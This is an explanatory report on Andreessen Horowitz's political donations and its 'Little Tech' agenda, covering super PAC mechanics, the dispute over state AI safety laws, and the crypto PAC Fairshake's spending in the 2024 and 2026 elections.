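# Andreessen Horowitz's political spending and its Little Tech agenda

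## The firm, the ways it can spend on politics, and the dispute over state AI laws

Andreessen Horowitz is an American venture capital firm based in Menlo Park, California. Marc Andreessen, who co-created the early web browser Mosaic and co-founded Netscape, started it with Ben Horowitz in 2009. The short name a16z refers to the sixteen letters between the A of Andreessen and the z of Horowitz. The firm stayed out of electoral politics until December 2023. By May 2026, the firm and its two founders had given more than $115 million to federal politics in the current two-year election cycle. The Latin Times, citing a count by The New York Times, reported that this made them the largest known donors of the midterms, ahead of George Soros at $102.9 million.

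The firm's political spending follows its investments in cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. Much of the AI dispute is over whether states such as California and New York may set safety rules for the companies that build the most capable models, or whether Congress should set a single national rule. The firm says it is defending "Little Tech", its term for technology startups rather than large established companies. The Latin Times described the spending as an attempt to build "a political firewall" around industries in which the firm has invested heavily. Both descriptions could be true, because a venture capital firm profits when the startups it owns stakes in do well.

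### What a16z does and what it owns

A venture capital firm buys shares in young private companies with money from large investors, such as university endowments and pension funds. These investors, called limited partners, usually wait years for their money, until a company lists on a stock exchange or a bigger company buys it. The firm keeps an annual fee and a share of the profits.

A few startups produce nearly all the returns. Andreessen and Horowitz estimated in the April 2009 offering document for their first fund that only about 15 technology companies founded in a given year would ever reach $100 million in annual revenue. Those 15 would account for roughly 97 percent of the stock market value of all the companies founded that year. Packy McCormick reports these figures in *a16z*, an essay about the firm in his newsletter, Not Boring.

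That first fund came to $300 million. As of April 30, 2026, the firm had more than $100 billion under management, according to a16z's *Who We Are*. Most of that money belongs to the limited partners, so the total reflects the firm's reach, not its founders' wealth. The firm raised over $15 billion in January 2026, including $6.75 billion for growth-stage companies, $3 billion for a group of other venture strategies, $1.7 billion each for infrastructure and applications, and smaller sums for defense and health, according to a16z's *About Us*. It later enlarged the growth fund to $8.5 billion. In May it raised $2.2 billion for a fifth crypto fund, according to Weiss (2026) in *Andreessen Horowitz’s crypto arm raises $2.2 billion for fifth venture fund*. In August the firm's lawyers at Cooley announced another fund, of $1.1 billion, in *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026).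 That fund is for AI hardware, from chips and memory to data centers, according to a16z's *The Machine Age Fund*. The year's fundraising comes to about $20 billion.

The firm has stakes in several of the leading AI laboratories. A shorter version of the same essay, which the firm ran in its own newsletter (McCormick, in *The Power Brokers*), lists a16z as an investor in ten of the 15 most valuable private companies. Among the ten are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Elon Musk's xAI; Safe Superintelligence; the self-driving car company Waymo; and Databricks, a data and AI company that makes up 23 percent of the net value of the firm's funds. McCormick is not a neutral source, since he used to advise the firm's crypto arm and Andreessen has invested in his fund, both of which he discloses. But OpenAI also named a16z among the co-leaders of its latest funding round, which closed in March 2026. The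 round raised $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026).

The longer version of McCormick's essay adds Thinking Machines Lab, another model developer, to the list. In *Investing in Mistral*, three of the firm's investors, Midha, Bornstein and Radovanovic, explained its backing of Mistral AI, a French laboratory that publishes its models for others to run and modify. Midha sits on Mistral's board. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes closely with OpenAI, is not among McCormick's ten. It has pledged $20 million to Public First, a group on the other side of the AI fight that wants stricter rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*.

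The firm's interest in crypto is older. Its crypto arm, a16z crypto, says it has been investing since 2013, and it has raised $9.8 billion over five funds, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz*. Its great success is Coinbase, an exchange for digital currencies. The Coinbase investment paid limited partners $7 billion before fees, according to McCormick. Other holdings include the trading protocol Uniswap, the prediction market Kalshi and Anchorage Digital, which stores crypto for institutions. Outsiders cannot compile a complete list because the firm leaves out companies that have not agreed to disclosure and its unannounced purchases of publicly traded digital assets, according to a notice on a16z crypto's *Portfolio*.

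These holdings fit the name Little Tech a little awkwardly, since one of the companies is worth $852 billion. The firm also often makes money when an incumbent buys a startup or a startup becomes an incumbent. a16z's *Builders We've Backed* includes Instagram, which Facebook bought, GitHub and Skype, which Microsoft bought, and Facebook itself. Critics who treat a16z as a front for OpenAI have to explain why it also holds hundreds of small companies that fit the label well, while its admirers have to explain the large ones.

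### Why regulation matters to such a firm

The firm's returns depend heavily on its biggest successes. Anne Martin, who manages Wesleyan University's endowment, one of the firm's investors, gave McCormick the example of a $1.6 billion AI infrastructure fund that owns 8 percent of a company when it is sold or listed. For that stake alone to pay back the fund, the company must be worth $20 billion. If a new law cut the price buyers would pay for the company by a quarter, the stake would be worth $1.2 billion, leaving the fund $400 million short. At the same 8 percent ownership, a fivefold return on the $15 billion of January 2026 would require companies with a combined value of about $940 billion. Few sectors offer growth on that scale, and AI is the obvious one.

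McCormick writes in the Not Boring version that the firm can no longer stay out of politics if it is to earn back the money in its funds. The firm describes its role more narrowly in its culture statement, where it says it takes public positions "only when they are directly related to creating new companies" and gives crypto regulation and stock market listing rules as examples.

The law affects crypto businesses very directly. If regulators treat a digital token as a security, the legal category that covers company shares, then whoever issues or trades it must meet rules written for stock markets, which many tokens could not meet. An exchange such as Coinbase can suddenly lose a line of business. But the industry does want some laws, since a law that makes a product clearly legal can raise the value of the companies that sell it. In 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal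 law on stablecoins (tokens that keep a fixed value, usually one dollar), and McCormick counts it among the successes of the firm and its allies.

AI laws can affect a16z's portfolio companies through costs, delays and liability. A developer may have to test a model and document the results before release, or answer in court for harm that somebody else did with it. Liability is the greatest concern for companies like Mistral, which cannot recall a model once they have published it. OpenAI can pay for a compliance department and a startup with ten employees cannot, so a rule that applies to everybody could protect OpenAI from competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when established companies shape rules for that purpose. A rule that applies only to the largest developers would instead favor startups. Because a16z has invested in both kinds of company, its financial interest does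 not determine its position on every bill, but it does give the firm a reason to resist anything that slows the whole sector.

McCormick argues that this is a healthy incentive, since a firm that needs new companies to succeed will work to keep markets open to them. That seems fair as a point about competition, but it does not address the case for safety rules, which concerns harm to people who are neither founders nor investors.

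### Lobbying, super PACs and nonprofit groups

Lobbying means paying people to argue a case to legislators and officials. The firm has a government affairs team with a permanent presence in Washington, according to Not Boring. Organizations that lobby Congress must report every quarter roughly how much they spent and which bills or issues they lobbied on, but they do not have to disclose what they asked for.

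For elections, federal law forbids corporations to give money to candidates for Congress and caps an individual's gift at $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle. Large sums therefore go to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs spend mostly on independent expenditures, which are advertisements, mailings and similar items that openly support or oppose a candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. They have existed since 2010, when federal courts ruled that the government could not cap money spent independently of candidates. They must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports online.

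A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues, and also in elections as long as electoral politics is not its main purpose. It usually does not have to disclose its donors publicly, which is why some donors choose to give this way.

Political networks often combine several of these bodies. Leading the Future, the AI super PAC that Andreessen and Horowitz help fund, has separate affiliates for spending on Republicans and Democrats, the Los Angeles Times reported.

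If a technology investor gives $1 million to the lead super PAC in April, the committee's next regular report to the FEC must show the investor's name and employer, and the date and amount of the gift. That report may come weeks after the gift, or months after it in a year without a federal election. A gift made just before a vote may not become public until after the vote.

In May, the lead super PAC passes the $1 million to its affiliate. Both committees report the transfer, but the affiliate's report lists the lead super PAC as the source and does not name the investor. Adding the two committees' receipts together also counts the same $1 million twice, a common mistake in totals for such networks.

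In June, the affiliate spends the money on a television advertisement against a House candidate. It must report the spending within 48 hours of the first broadcast, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before the election. The report must give the amount, the company paid, the candidate, and whether the advertisement supports or opposes that candidate. Viewers see a short notice with the affiliate's name and a statement that no candidate authorized the message. The advertisement itself may not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times found that Leading the Future planned to talk about issues such as immigration and economic opportunity, even where that meant leaving AI out.

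A patient reader can still trace an advertisement to the affiliate, then to the lead super PAC, and then to a list of donors. But nobody can match one donor's money to one advertisement, because the lead super PAC pools the money it receives.

If the investor had given the $1 million to a 501(c)(4) group, the group could have passed the money to a super PAC, whose report would normally list the group and not the investor. Both sides of the AI dispute use such groups. Defend our Values PAC, an affiliate of Public First, reported $50,000 from Public First Action Inc., the network's advocacy arm. Such an entry doesn't identify the original donor. Anthropic's $20 million is public because Anthropic chose to announce it.

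### State AI safety laws and preemption

The state AI laws at the center of the dispute apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Legislators define these companies using thresholds such as the computing power used to train a model, the cost of training, or the company's yearly revenue. A company above the thresholds must typically publish a plan for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. It must then follow the plan and report serious safety incidents to the state within a set time, and the state can seek fines if it does not. Most startups fall below the thresholds, which weakens the claim that these laws threaten Little Tech, although a threshold can be badly drawn and a later legislature can lower it.

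States acted first mainly because Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models when California and New York passed theirs. A bill in Congress must pass two chambers and usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, while one party often controls the whole of a state's government. States also have broad authority over public safety and consumer protection, and California is home to many of the companies concerned. There was also public demand for regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey that the Los Angeles Times cites, 58 percent of US adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, though this figure doesn't show whether they would prefer a state or a federal law.

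A developer that sells one product nationwide may then face many differing state laws, which the industry calls a patchwork. The industry proposes preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also expressly forbid states to legislate on a subject. A federal law may set a minimum and let states demand more, or set a single standard and forbid them to add to it. Congress could even block state laws for some years without replacing them. A president cannot override state laws by executive order alone, but can use an order to direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold certain grants.

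According to McCormick, a16z wants a comprehensive federal standard so that companies don't have to follow competing state rules. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic has opposed efforts to preempt state laws. Much of the dispute is about what would replace those laws, because a federal standard could end the patchwork of state rules whether it was strict or required nothing.

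## The firm's entry into politics, 2023 to 2024

Andreessen Horowitz stayed out of elections until December 2023, though its founders were already involved in them. Horowitz had donated only to Democrats for decades, according to Oppenheimer's *Ben Horowitz Is Boring*, a critical profile from the 2024 campaign. He gave hundreds of thousands of dollars, which Oppenheimer considers unremarkable for someone so wealthy. Andreessen alternated between the parties, depending on the candidate. When the two men changed sides in July 2024, both said they had been long-time Democrats, Chapman and Allison reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (2024).

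The founders were political donors all along, although they have since written that Little Tech had "run independent of politics" throughout their careers. That description may be fair to startups as an organized interest. In December 2023 the firm began to back candidates as part of its business, and on a much larger scale. By July 2024 each founder had given more than $24 million in a single election cycle, personally or through the firm.

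### The December 2023 post

Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* on December 14, 2023, that the firm would start supporting candidates based solely on whether they shared its views on technology. He described the firm as "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would support anyone in favor of a future built on technology and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off important technologies".

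Horowitz supported some regulation. He thought that good rules in the 1990s had let the internet industry grow while protecting consumers, and that bad ones had killed nuclear power and made climate change worse. He accepted that AI systems must operate within the law but rejected rules on "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". (FLOPs are arithmetic operations, used as a measure of computing power.) On crypto, he asked for clear rules to drive out bad actors. He complained that medical regulators still used an industrial-age model, so their safety measures risked harming more people than they saved.

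He also said a venture capital firm should take this on because startups needed their own representation in Washington. Large technology companies already had plenty and, in his view, used it to protect their monopolies.

Horowitz did not mention a budget. Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, responded five days later in *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* (2023). He saw little new in a company funding candidates who would help its investments, and he suspected that the founders might just want attention. He thought legislators had good reason to look closely at some of those investments. One was Civitai, a marketplace for AI models where, according to an investigation he cited, users could earn money by making nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes. Another was Axie Infinity, a crypto game that Karpf called a Ponzi scheme.

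His guess about attention was wrong. In April 2024 the founders devoted an episode of their podcast to regulation. *Politics & the Future of Tech* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) presented it as a conflict between Big Tech's political interests and a good technological future. At the end of May, Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's crypto arm, announced a $25 million gift to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. The gift brought the firm's total to $47 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

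### The Little Tech Agenda

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) named the program on July 5, 2024, in *The Little Tech Agenda*, which calls bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. Under this policy, the firm supports politicians who support Little Tech, opposes those who oppose it, and works "in good faith" with those who want to be supportive but have concerns. It does not consider their party or their positions on other issues. The middle group was new, since Horowitz's December post had divided politicians only into supporters and opponents.

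Their central argument is that regulatory capture holds back technology and the economy. In their account, a successful startup becomes a dominant company and seeks government protection from competition, and the market becomes a monopoly or cartel that the government enforces. With less competition, technology improves more slowly. Productivity growth falls, incomes stagnate, and politics becomes a fight over who gets what. They argue that new startups can break this cycle, but only if big companies cannot turn the government against them.

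The first steps of this argument are familiar economics, and examples are easy to find. The evidence for the later steps is thin. The founders point out that productivity growth is lower today than before the 1970s, despite fifty years of computers and the internet. But the slowdown began long before the policies they complain about, and it coincided with the decades when venture capital built Silicon Valley. They don't estimate how much of the slowdown regulatory capture caused. They also point to rising prices in education, health care and housing, but capture is one of several possible explanations for those.

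The founders then make six complaints against the federal government:

- Agencies use investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble new industries such as blockchain.
- Agencies are getting permission to do the same to AI.
- Agencies press banks to cut off startups and founders they dislike.
- Agencies block big companies from buying startups.
- Federal buyers, especially in defense and intelligence, favor incumbents over startups.
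- The government proposes to tax unrealized capital gains, meaning increases in the value of things their owner has not sold.

Some of these complaints don't follow from the argument about capture. The founders don't claim that incumbents were behind the tax proposal, and the complaint about acquisitions is a demand that incumbents be free to buy their young rivals. The founders explain the government's hostility more loosely, blaming it partly on deliberate decisions, partly on drift, and partly on the absence of startups from Washington, which political spending could fix.

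The founders make broad positive proposals but name no bill for any of them. They want to strip incumbents of their protection in health care, education and housing, and to rebuild American manufacturing around automation and AI. They want new companies to supply the military with autonomous systems, environmental rules to allow more nuclear power, and immigration rules to admit more skilled graduates. They also want the government to help American technology companies abroad, against China and what they call a "regulation-crazed EU". Some of the proposals would benefit people with no stake in the firm, and others, such as the military contracts, would create customers for companies the firm invests in.

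### The endorsement of Trump

Eleven days after the essay, the founders released a 90-minute podcast explaining why they would support Donald Trump. According to Fortune, their three main reasons were taxes, AI and crypto.

Andreessen called the Biden administration's proposed tax on unrealized gains "the final straw". The proposal set an annual rate of 25 percent, with a threshold of $100 million. Suppose a founder already above the threshold sees her shares rise by $80 million because investors paid a higher price in the latest funding round. On Andreessen's reading, she would owe $20 million in cash without having sold anything, and would have to sell part of her company to pay. He argued that nobody would start a company on those terms and that venture capital would end.

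The $100 million threshold weakens this argument a good deal, because most people who run small startups are worth far less and would have paid nothing. Andreessen answered that the threshold would fall over time and the rate would rise, which is possible but is a prediction about later laws. He would have been above the threshold from the start. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm, cites a Forbes estimate of $1.9 billion for his fortune.

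The founders objected to an executive order on AI that Biden had signed in 2023. Andreessen said it would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies with the largest computers. The founders said they had warned Biden officials that regulating the technology, instead of its applications, could mean banning kinds of mathematics. According to Andreessen, who said he was quoting "verbatim", the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same with any mathematics that led AI in a bad direction.

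Fortune did not name the officials or include a response from them, so its account of the private conversation relies on the founders' word. That makes it weak evidence of what the administration intended to do, though it may be better evidence of why the founders turned against the administration. Oppenheimer adds that they were frustrated at not getting a meeting with Biden himself, while Trump had a long lunch with them, and he suspects that hurt feelings played a part.

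The founders accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) of going outside the law to crush the crypto industry through repeated enforcement cases. Fortune noted that they left out the reasons for the scrutiny, above all the 2022 collapse of the crypto exchange FTX and the fraud it exposed.

On October 4, Horowitz wrote to the firm's employees that he and his wife, Felicia, would make a "significant donation" to groups supporting Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. He said the reason was friendship, as he had known Harris for more than ten years. Harris had not yet stated her technology policy, he wrote, so the firm would not change its position. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) published the letter.

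Nobody appears to have confirmed the gift. Carson and McBride's *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (2024) also described it as a plan, and later accounts of his giving do not list it. He may still have kept the promise, because he had pledged money to "entities" that supported the campaign, which could include nonprofits that keep their donors' names private.

### What the firm and its founders gave

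The New York Times counted about $63 million in federal donations from the firm and its founders in the 2024 cycle, according to Coinlive. By May 2026, it had counted over $115.5 million for the 2026 cycle, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. The Times still ranked them first in August, with $115.3 million, in a list that RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026) reproduces.

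The table breaks down these totals by recipient. The figures come from press and watchdog reports on FEC filings, except the amounts for other recipients, which were calculated by subtraction.

| Recipient | 2024 cycle | 2026 cycle | Who gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake and its affiliates | $47 million | $47.5 million | The firm, though filings attribute at least $44 million of the 2024 money to the founders |
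| Leading the Future | Not yet founded | $50 million | The founders, $25 million each |
| Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC | $7 million | None reported | Andreessen $4.5 million, Horowitz $2.5 million |
| MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC | None reported | $12 million | The firm and its founders |
| Trump's 2024 campaign and Republican Party committees | $844,600 | $900,000 | Andreessen |
| Other recipients | About $8 million | About $5 million | The firm and its founders |
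| Total | About $63 million | $115.5 million | |

The founders began their giving to Trump's side with $2.5 million each to Right for America, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024), and Andreessen later added $2 million. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the group concentrated on Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania. Andreessen also gave $3 million to MAGA Inc. in spring 2025.

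For the 2024 cycle, the firm's donations are hard to separate from its founders'. In 2023 the two founders gave $19 million to Fairshake under their own names and $1.5 million to each of its two affiliates, according to Blockworks' *A16z backs crypto super PACs with $25M donation*. The firm must have counted this $22 million toward its announced total of $47 million. Chapman and Allison found $44 million in donations to Fairshake in FEC records under the name AH Capital Management, the firm's management company, with half attributed to each founder.

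In the 2026 cycle, the firm gave the $47.5 million to Fairshake. Some accounts also credit it with the $50 million to Leading the Future, but Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses FEC data, lists the two founders as the donors. Adding Andreessen's gifts to MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee brings the founders' personal share to at least $53.9 million. The published totals do not split the remaining roughly $14 million between the firm and the founders.

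Whether the firm ranks first depends partly on which election cycle one gift is counted in. On November 6, 2024, the day after the general election, a16z gave over $23 million to crypto super PACs. The Times must have counted that money toward 2026, because adding it to the earlier $47 million would exceed the $63 million it counted for 2024. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, evidently counted it toward 2024, for which it reports $70 million to crypto super PACs. Combining the two counts would therefore include the gift twice. If the gift is counted toward 2024, the firm's 2026 total falls to about $92 million, less than George Soros's $102.9 million, though his total would also fall if it includes gifts from the weeks just after the election.

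The firm spent far less on lobbying, $6.24 million at the federal level from 2023 through 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project.

### Whether the firm is non-partisan

About 84 percent of the 2026 total went to Fairshake and Leading the Future, two groups that each support both Republicans and Democrats. The firm's policy staff also comes from both parties, according to *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*.

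The partners' gifts to individual candidates have also gone to both parties. Follow the Crypto, a site that tracks the crypto industry's political spending, lists contributions from the firm and its partners up to April 2026, including $21,000 each to House Democratic leaders Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar and $35,000 to Tom Emmer, a House Republican leader.

Most of the remaining $18 million went to Republican groups, including $12.9 million to MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee. Follow the Crypto lists about $2.5 million to the main party committees and super PACs for electing Republicans to the House and Senate. The Democrats' Senate committee received $188,600. The Times ranking from August labels the founders Republican.

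These gifts are hard to reconcile with the promise to judge politicians one by one. A committee for electing Senate Republicans supports its candidates because they are Republicans, including any who would vote against the firm on AI or crypto. It seems sensible for a single-issue donor to help one party win, because the majority party decides which bills come to a vote and the president appoints the regulators. But that is a reason to give along party lines rather than judge each politician separately.

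Horowitz's letter about Harris supports the firm's case better, since he treated its position as open to change if she announced policies it liked. Harris lost, so nobody knows whether the firm would have changed its position. The firm's ties to Trump grew closer after the election. Andreessen said he was spending "half" his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, helping with policy and appointments. Scott Kupor, a managing partner at the firm for over 16 years, became director of the federal government's personnel office, and in March 2026 Andreessen joined Trump's council of science and technology advisers. "Single-issue" therefore describes the firm's record better than "non-partisan" does.

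### Whether the agenda is self-serving

Karpf returned to the subject six days after the essay in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024), which argues that "Little Tech" is a new name for the old practice of an investment firm spending money to raise the value of what it owns. In Karpf's account, the firm owns crypto, so it wants crypto companies to regulate themselves. It owns AI startups, so it wants the government to leave AI alone while still buying from its portfolio companies. It objects to Big Tech as a competitor but welcomes it as a buyer of the firm's startups. It also opposes taxes on its investment gains.

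The early spending fits this account well. Horowitz had written in December about AI, crypto and medicine, yet about three quarters of the 2024-cycle money went to super PACs devoted to crypto, an industry that was already fighting the SEC. The complaint about acquisitions fits too, because a firm that cared only about competition would have mixed feelings when Google or Meta bought a young rival. Blocking such sales may well leave fewer startups, as the firm could argue, because investors fund startups partly in the hope of selling them, but each sale still makes an incumbent bigger.

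Karpf overreaches in places. He writes that the firm opposes having a Federal Trade Commission that prevents outright fraud, but Horowitz had asked for rules against bad actors in crypto, and the essay contains no objection to fraud cases as such. Karpf also predicted that the firm would adopt yet another term before 2026, but it has kept "Little Tech".

The best reply to Karpf is that a self-serving argument can still be correct. Compliance costs can keep small companies out of a market whether or not a16z profits from saying so. Small startups cannot afford lobbyists, and their investors are the obvious people to speak for them. Oppenheimer, who makes much the same charge as Karpf, accepts that the founders may believe their own account.

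But this reply works only where the investor and the startup want the same thing. A small company has reason to fear a costly rule on AI models, but much less reason to fear a tax that starts at $100 million, the proposal Andreessen said had tipped him toward Trump.

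## Fairshake: the crypto super PAC that served as the model

Most of Andreessen Horowitz's political money in the 2024 cycle went to Fairshake, which supports or attacks candidates for Congress only over cryptocurrency. Leading the Future later copied Fairshake's design, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* (2025).

### Donors and committees

Fairshake registered with the FEC in March 2023. Its filings don't name its founders, but Coinbase, Andreessen Horowitz and Ripple, a blockchain payments company, have supplied most of its money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $2.5 million each on October 23, 2023, and another $7 million each on December 13, the day before Horowitz announced in a post that the firm was entering politics.

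The table includes gifts from each company's executives and partners. The 2024 figures come from Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*, cover only the lead committee, and stop shortly before the election. The 2026 figures come from Citation Needed's *FairShake* and cover the lead committee and its affiliates.

| Donor | 2024 cycle | 2026 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | $46.5 million | $64.3 million |
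| Ripple | $45 million | $48.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $44 million | $24 million |
| All donors | $162.5 million | $147.1 million |

By these figures, the firm's share fell from 27 percent to 16 percent, but neither column includes the more than $23 million it gave just after the 2024 election.

Donors mostly give to the lead committee, which passes money to two affiliates. Defend American Jobs supports Republicans, and Protect Progress supports Democrats. In the 2026 cycle, the lead committee raised $138.4 million but spent only $19.3 million under its own name. Defend American Jobs raised $8.3 million and spent $104.9 million, while Protect Progress raised $350,000 and spent $30.2 million. A viewer in Ohio would have seen an advertisement from Defend American Jobs, whose name doesn't mention crypto.

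This arrangement lets Fairshake enter both parties' primaries and call itself non-partisan, but its spending leans Republican. In the 2026 cycle it spent $30.5 million supporting Democrats and $108 million supporting Republicans or attacking two challengers to Republican senators, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Dan Osborn in Nebraska. It spent nothing to oppose a Republican.

The Cedar Innovation Foundation, a 501(c)(4) group, has run ads against senators skeptical of crypto. It shares a spokesman with Fairshake but denies any formal connection. As with other 501(c)(4) groups, outsiders cannot tell how much more the companies that fund Fairshake may be spending through it.

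### How Fairshake uses its money

Fairshake announces how much money it has long before it spends it. Just before the 2024 election, it had more than $30 million in the bank and $48 million in commitments for the next cycle (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). At the start of 2026, it had $193 million (The Texas Tribune, 2026), of which $64 million was left over from 2024 and $129 million was new (White, 2026). Molly White, a critic of the crypto industry, runs Follow the Crypto and the newsletter Citation Needed.

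A reserve of that size can influence legislators who never face an advertisement, because they know a vote against the industry might bring one. The threat works only if Fairshake sometimes carries it out, so it spends heavily against a few opponents. According to Transformer, a person familiar with Fairshake's approach told The New Yorker that "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wrote that crypto had not invented this strategy, but he thought no other industry had raised so much directly from corporations and used it so openly as a threat.

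Many of the advertisements do not mention crypto. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from the drug and oil industries. Avoiding crypto is probably a sound tactic, since few voters choose a senator over the legal status of tokens. But it weakens the industry's claim that the results were a verdict on crypto, because people who had watched advertisements about something else were hardly voting on that issue. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, made the claim after the 2024 election when he declared that "the crypto voter has spoken", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Bitcoiners celebrate as $40 million campaign brings down Ohio Sen. Sherrod Brown*.

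Fairshake also spends smaller sums on many allies who would probably win anyway. Early in 2024 it spent almost $1.3 million on House candidates from both parties, including Republican Dusty Johnson and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, according to *Fairshake* (2024), a profile by FactCheck.org. In White's view, these sums reward loyalty and raise the network's win rate, which Fairshake put at 91 percent for 2024.

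### Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown in 2024

Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections, none of it on presidential candidates, according to Deccan Herald's *The crypto industry spent more than $130 million on the election*.

The first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for an open Senate seat in California. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against her, reportedly because it saw her as a likely ally of Elizabeth Warren, the Senate's best-known critic of crypto. California puts candidates of all parties on one primary ballot, and the top two go on to the general election. Porter came third with about 15 percent of the vote. Adam Schiff, another Democrat, and Steve Garvey, a Republican, each received about 32 percent.

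The advertisements would have had to take away roughly as many votes as she received to keep her out of the top two. That seems like a large effect for $10 million in a state the size of California. Other candidates could take her defeat as a warning, whatever caused it.

Brown, a three-term Democratic senator from Ohio, was a more important opponent because he chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had called for strict oversight of crypto companies. Defend American Jobs spent about $40.1 million to help his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, who had founded a blockchain company. Moreno won 50.2 percent to 46.4 percent. "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate," Fairshake spokesman Josh Vlasto said, according to Common Dreams' *Crypto Industry's $40 Million Defeat of Pro-Worker Sherrod Brown Called 'Obscene'* (2024).

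Vlasto's claim is more plausible here than it would be for Porter. The margin was under four points, and Moreno had begun with almost no name recognition, so advertisements introducing him could have made a difference. But Moreno would have had a good chance without Fairshake. Donald Trump won Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate. The race also drew more advertising money than any earlier Senate race, so voters saw the crypto-funded advertisements among many others.

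### The crypto laws that followed

The day before the 2024 election, a16z crypto published *A long-term view of crypto policy* (2024), in which it asked Congress for a stablecoin law that encouraged competition, a comprehensive law on crypto market structure, and a way for decentralized networks to comply with the rules. Congress has since passed a stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act of 2025.

The market structure bill, called the Clarity Act, would divide oversight of digital assets between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which the industry has found more lenient. The House passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025. It failed in the Senate on September 15, 2026, when a vote to take it up went 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026).

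The crypto industry helped elect dozens of lawmakers who later helped pass the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law, according to CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*. Those seats alone cannot explain the House votes. Defeating the Clarity Act would have required 80 members to switch sides, far more than the number of House seats Fairshake's money could have tipped in 2024. The GENIUS Act passed the same day by a wider margin.

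Fear of the reserve could have influenced many more members, and according to Transformer it probably did. But campaign finance records can't show whether it did, and Republicans had another reason to vote yes, because Trump wanted crypto legislation. White gives the example of two Florida Republicans, Randy Fine and Jimmy Patronis. Crypto groups spent more than $2 million to help them win special elections in 2025, and both then voted for the two bills, though they might well have done so anyway.

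Regulators also changed course under Trump, and the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase. Fairshake deserves little direct credit for that, since it spent nothing on the presidential race and the president appoints the commissioners. The founders' separate gifts to pro-Trump groups are a more likely influence, though Engadget cautions that donations alone cannot explain such changes.

The Clarity Act's failure in the Senate is better evidence of the money's limits. Protect Progress spent $10 million in 2024 to help elect Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. He spent months negotiating the bill and voted for it in committee in May 2026 but against it on the floor, according to Freedom Bunker's *They're F**ked* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. Angela Alsobrooks, a Maryland Democrat, did the same.

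A dispute between banks and crypto companies over rewards for holding stablecoins had already slowed the bill. The decisive obstacle was Trump's crypto fortune, according to The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026). Democrats wanted stricter ethics rules, but Republicans offered a provision that Trump's Justice Department would enforce and that would expire when he left office. Alsobrooks called it "an unserious offer", White reported. The SEC and CFTC have kept writing crypto rules without the bill, but a later administration can undo those rules more easily than a law.

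### The 2026 elections

Six days after the Senate vote, Fairshake announced that it would spend $30 million to stop Brown, who was running for Ohio's other Senate seat against the Republican Jon Husted. It eventually spent $56.5 million. The Digital Freedom Fund, a pro-Trump group that the crypto investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss support, spent another $7.5 million, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). Together they spent $64 million, but Brown won 49.7 percent to 45.5 percent, with about 97 percent of the vote counted.

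Brown lost by about four points when crypto groups spent $40 million against him, and won by about four when they spent $64 million. The comparison is imperfect, because in the second race he faced a different opponent in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Still, it suggests that the national mood mattered more than the advertising, which is also a reason to doubt Fairshake's claim about 2024.

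The threat of spending may have affected Brown's language. Ackley of Bloomberg Government found his campaign measured on crypto in February, when it promised he would "keep an open mind". He later pledged to take on the "crypto/data center crowd".

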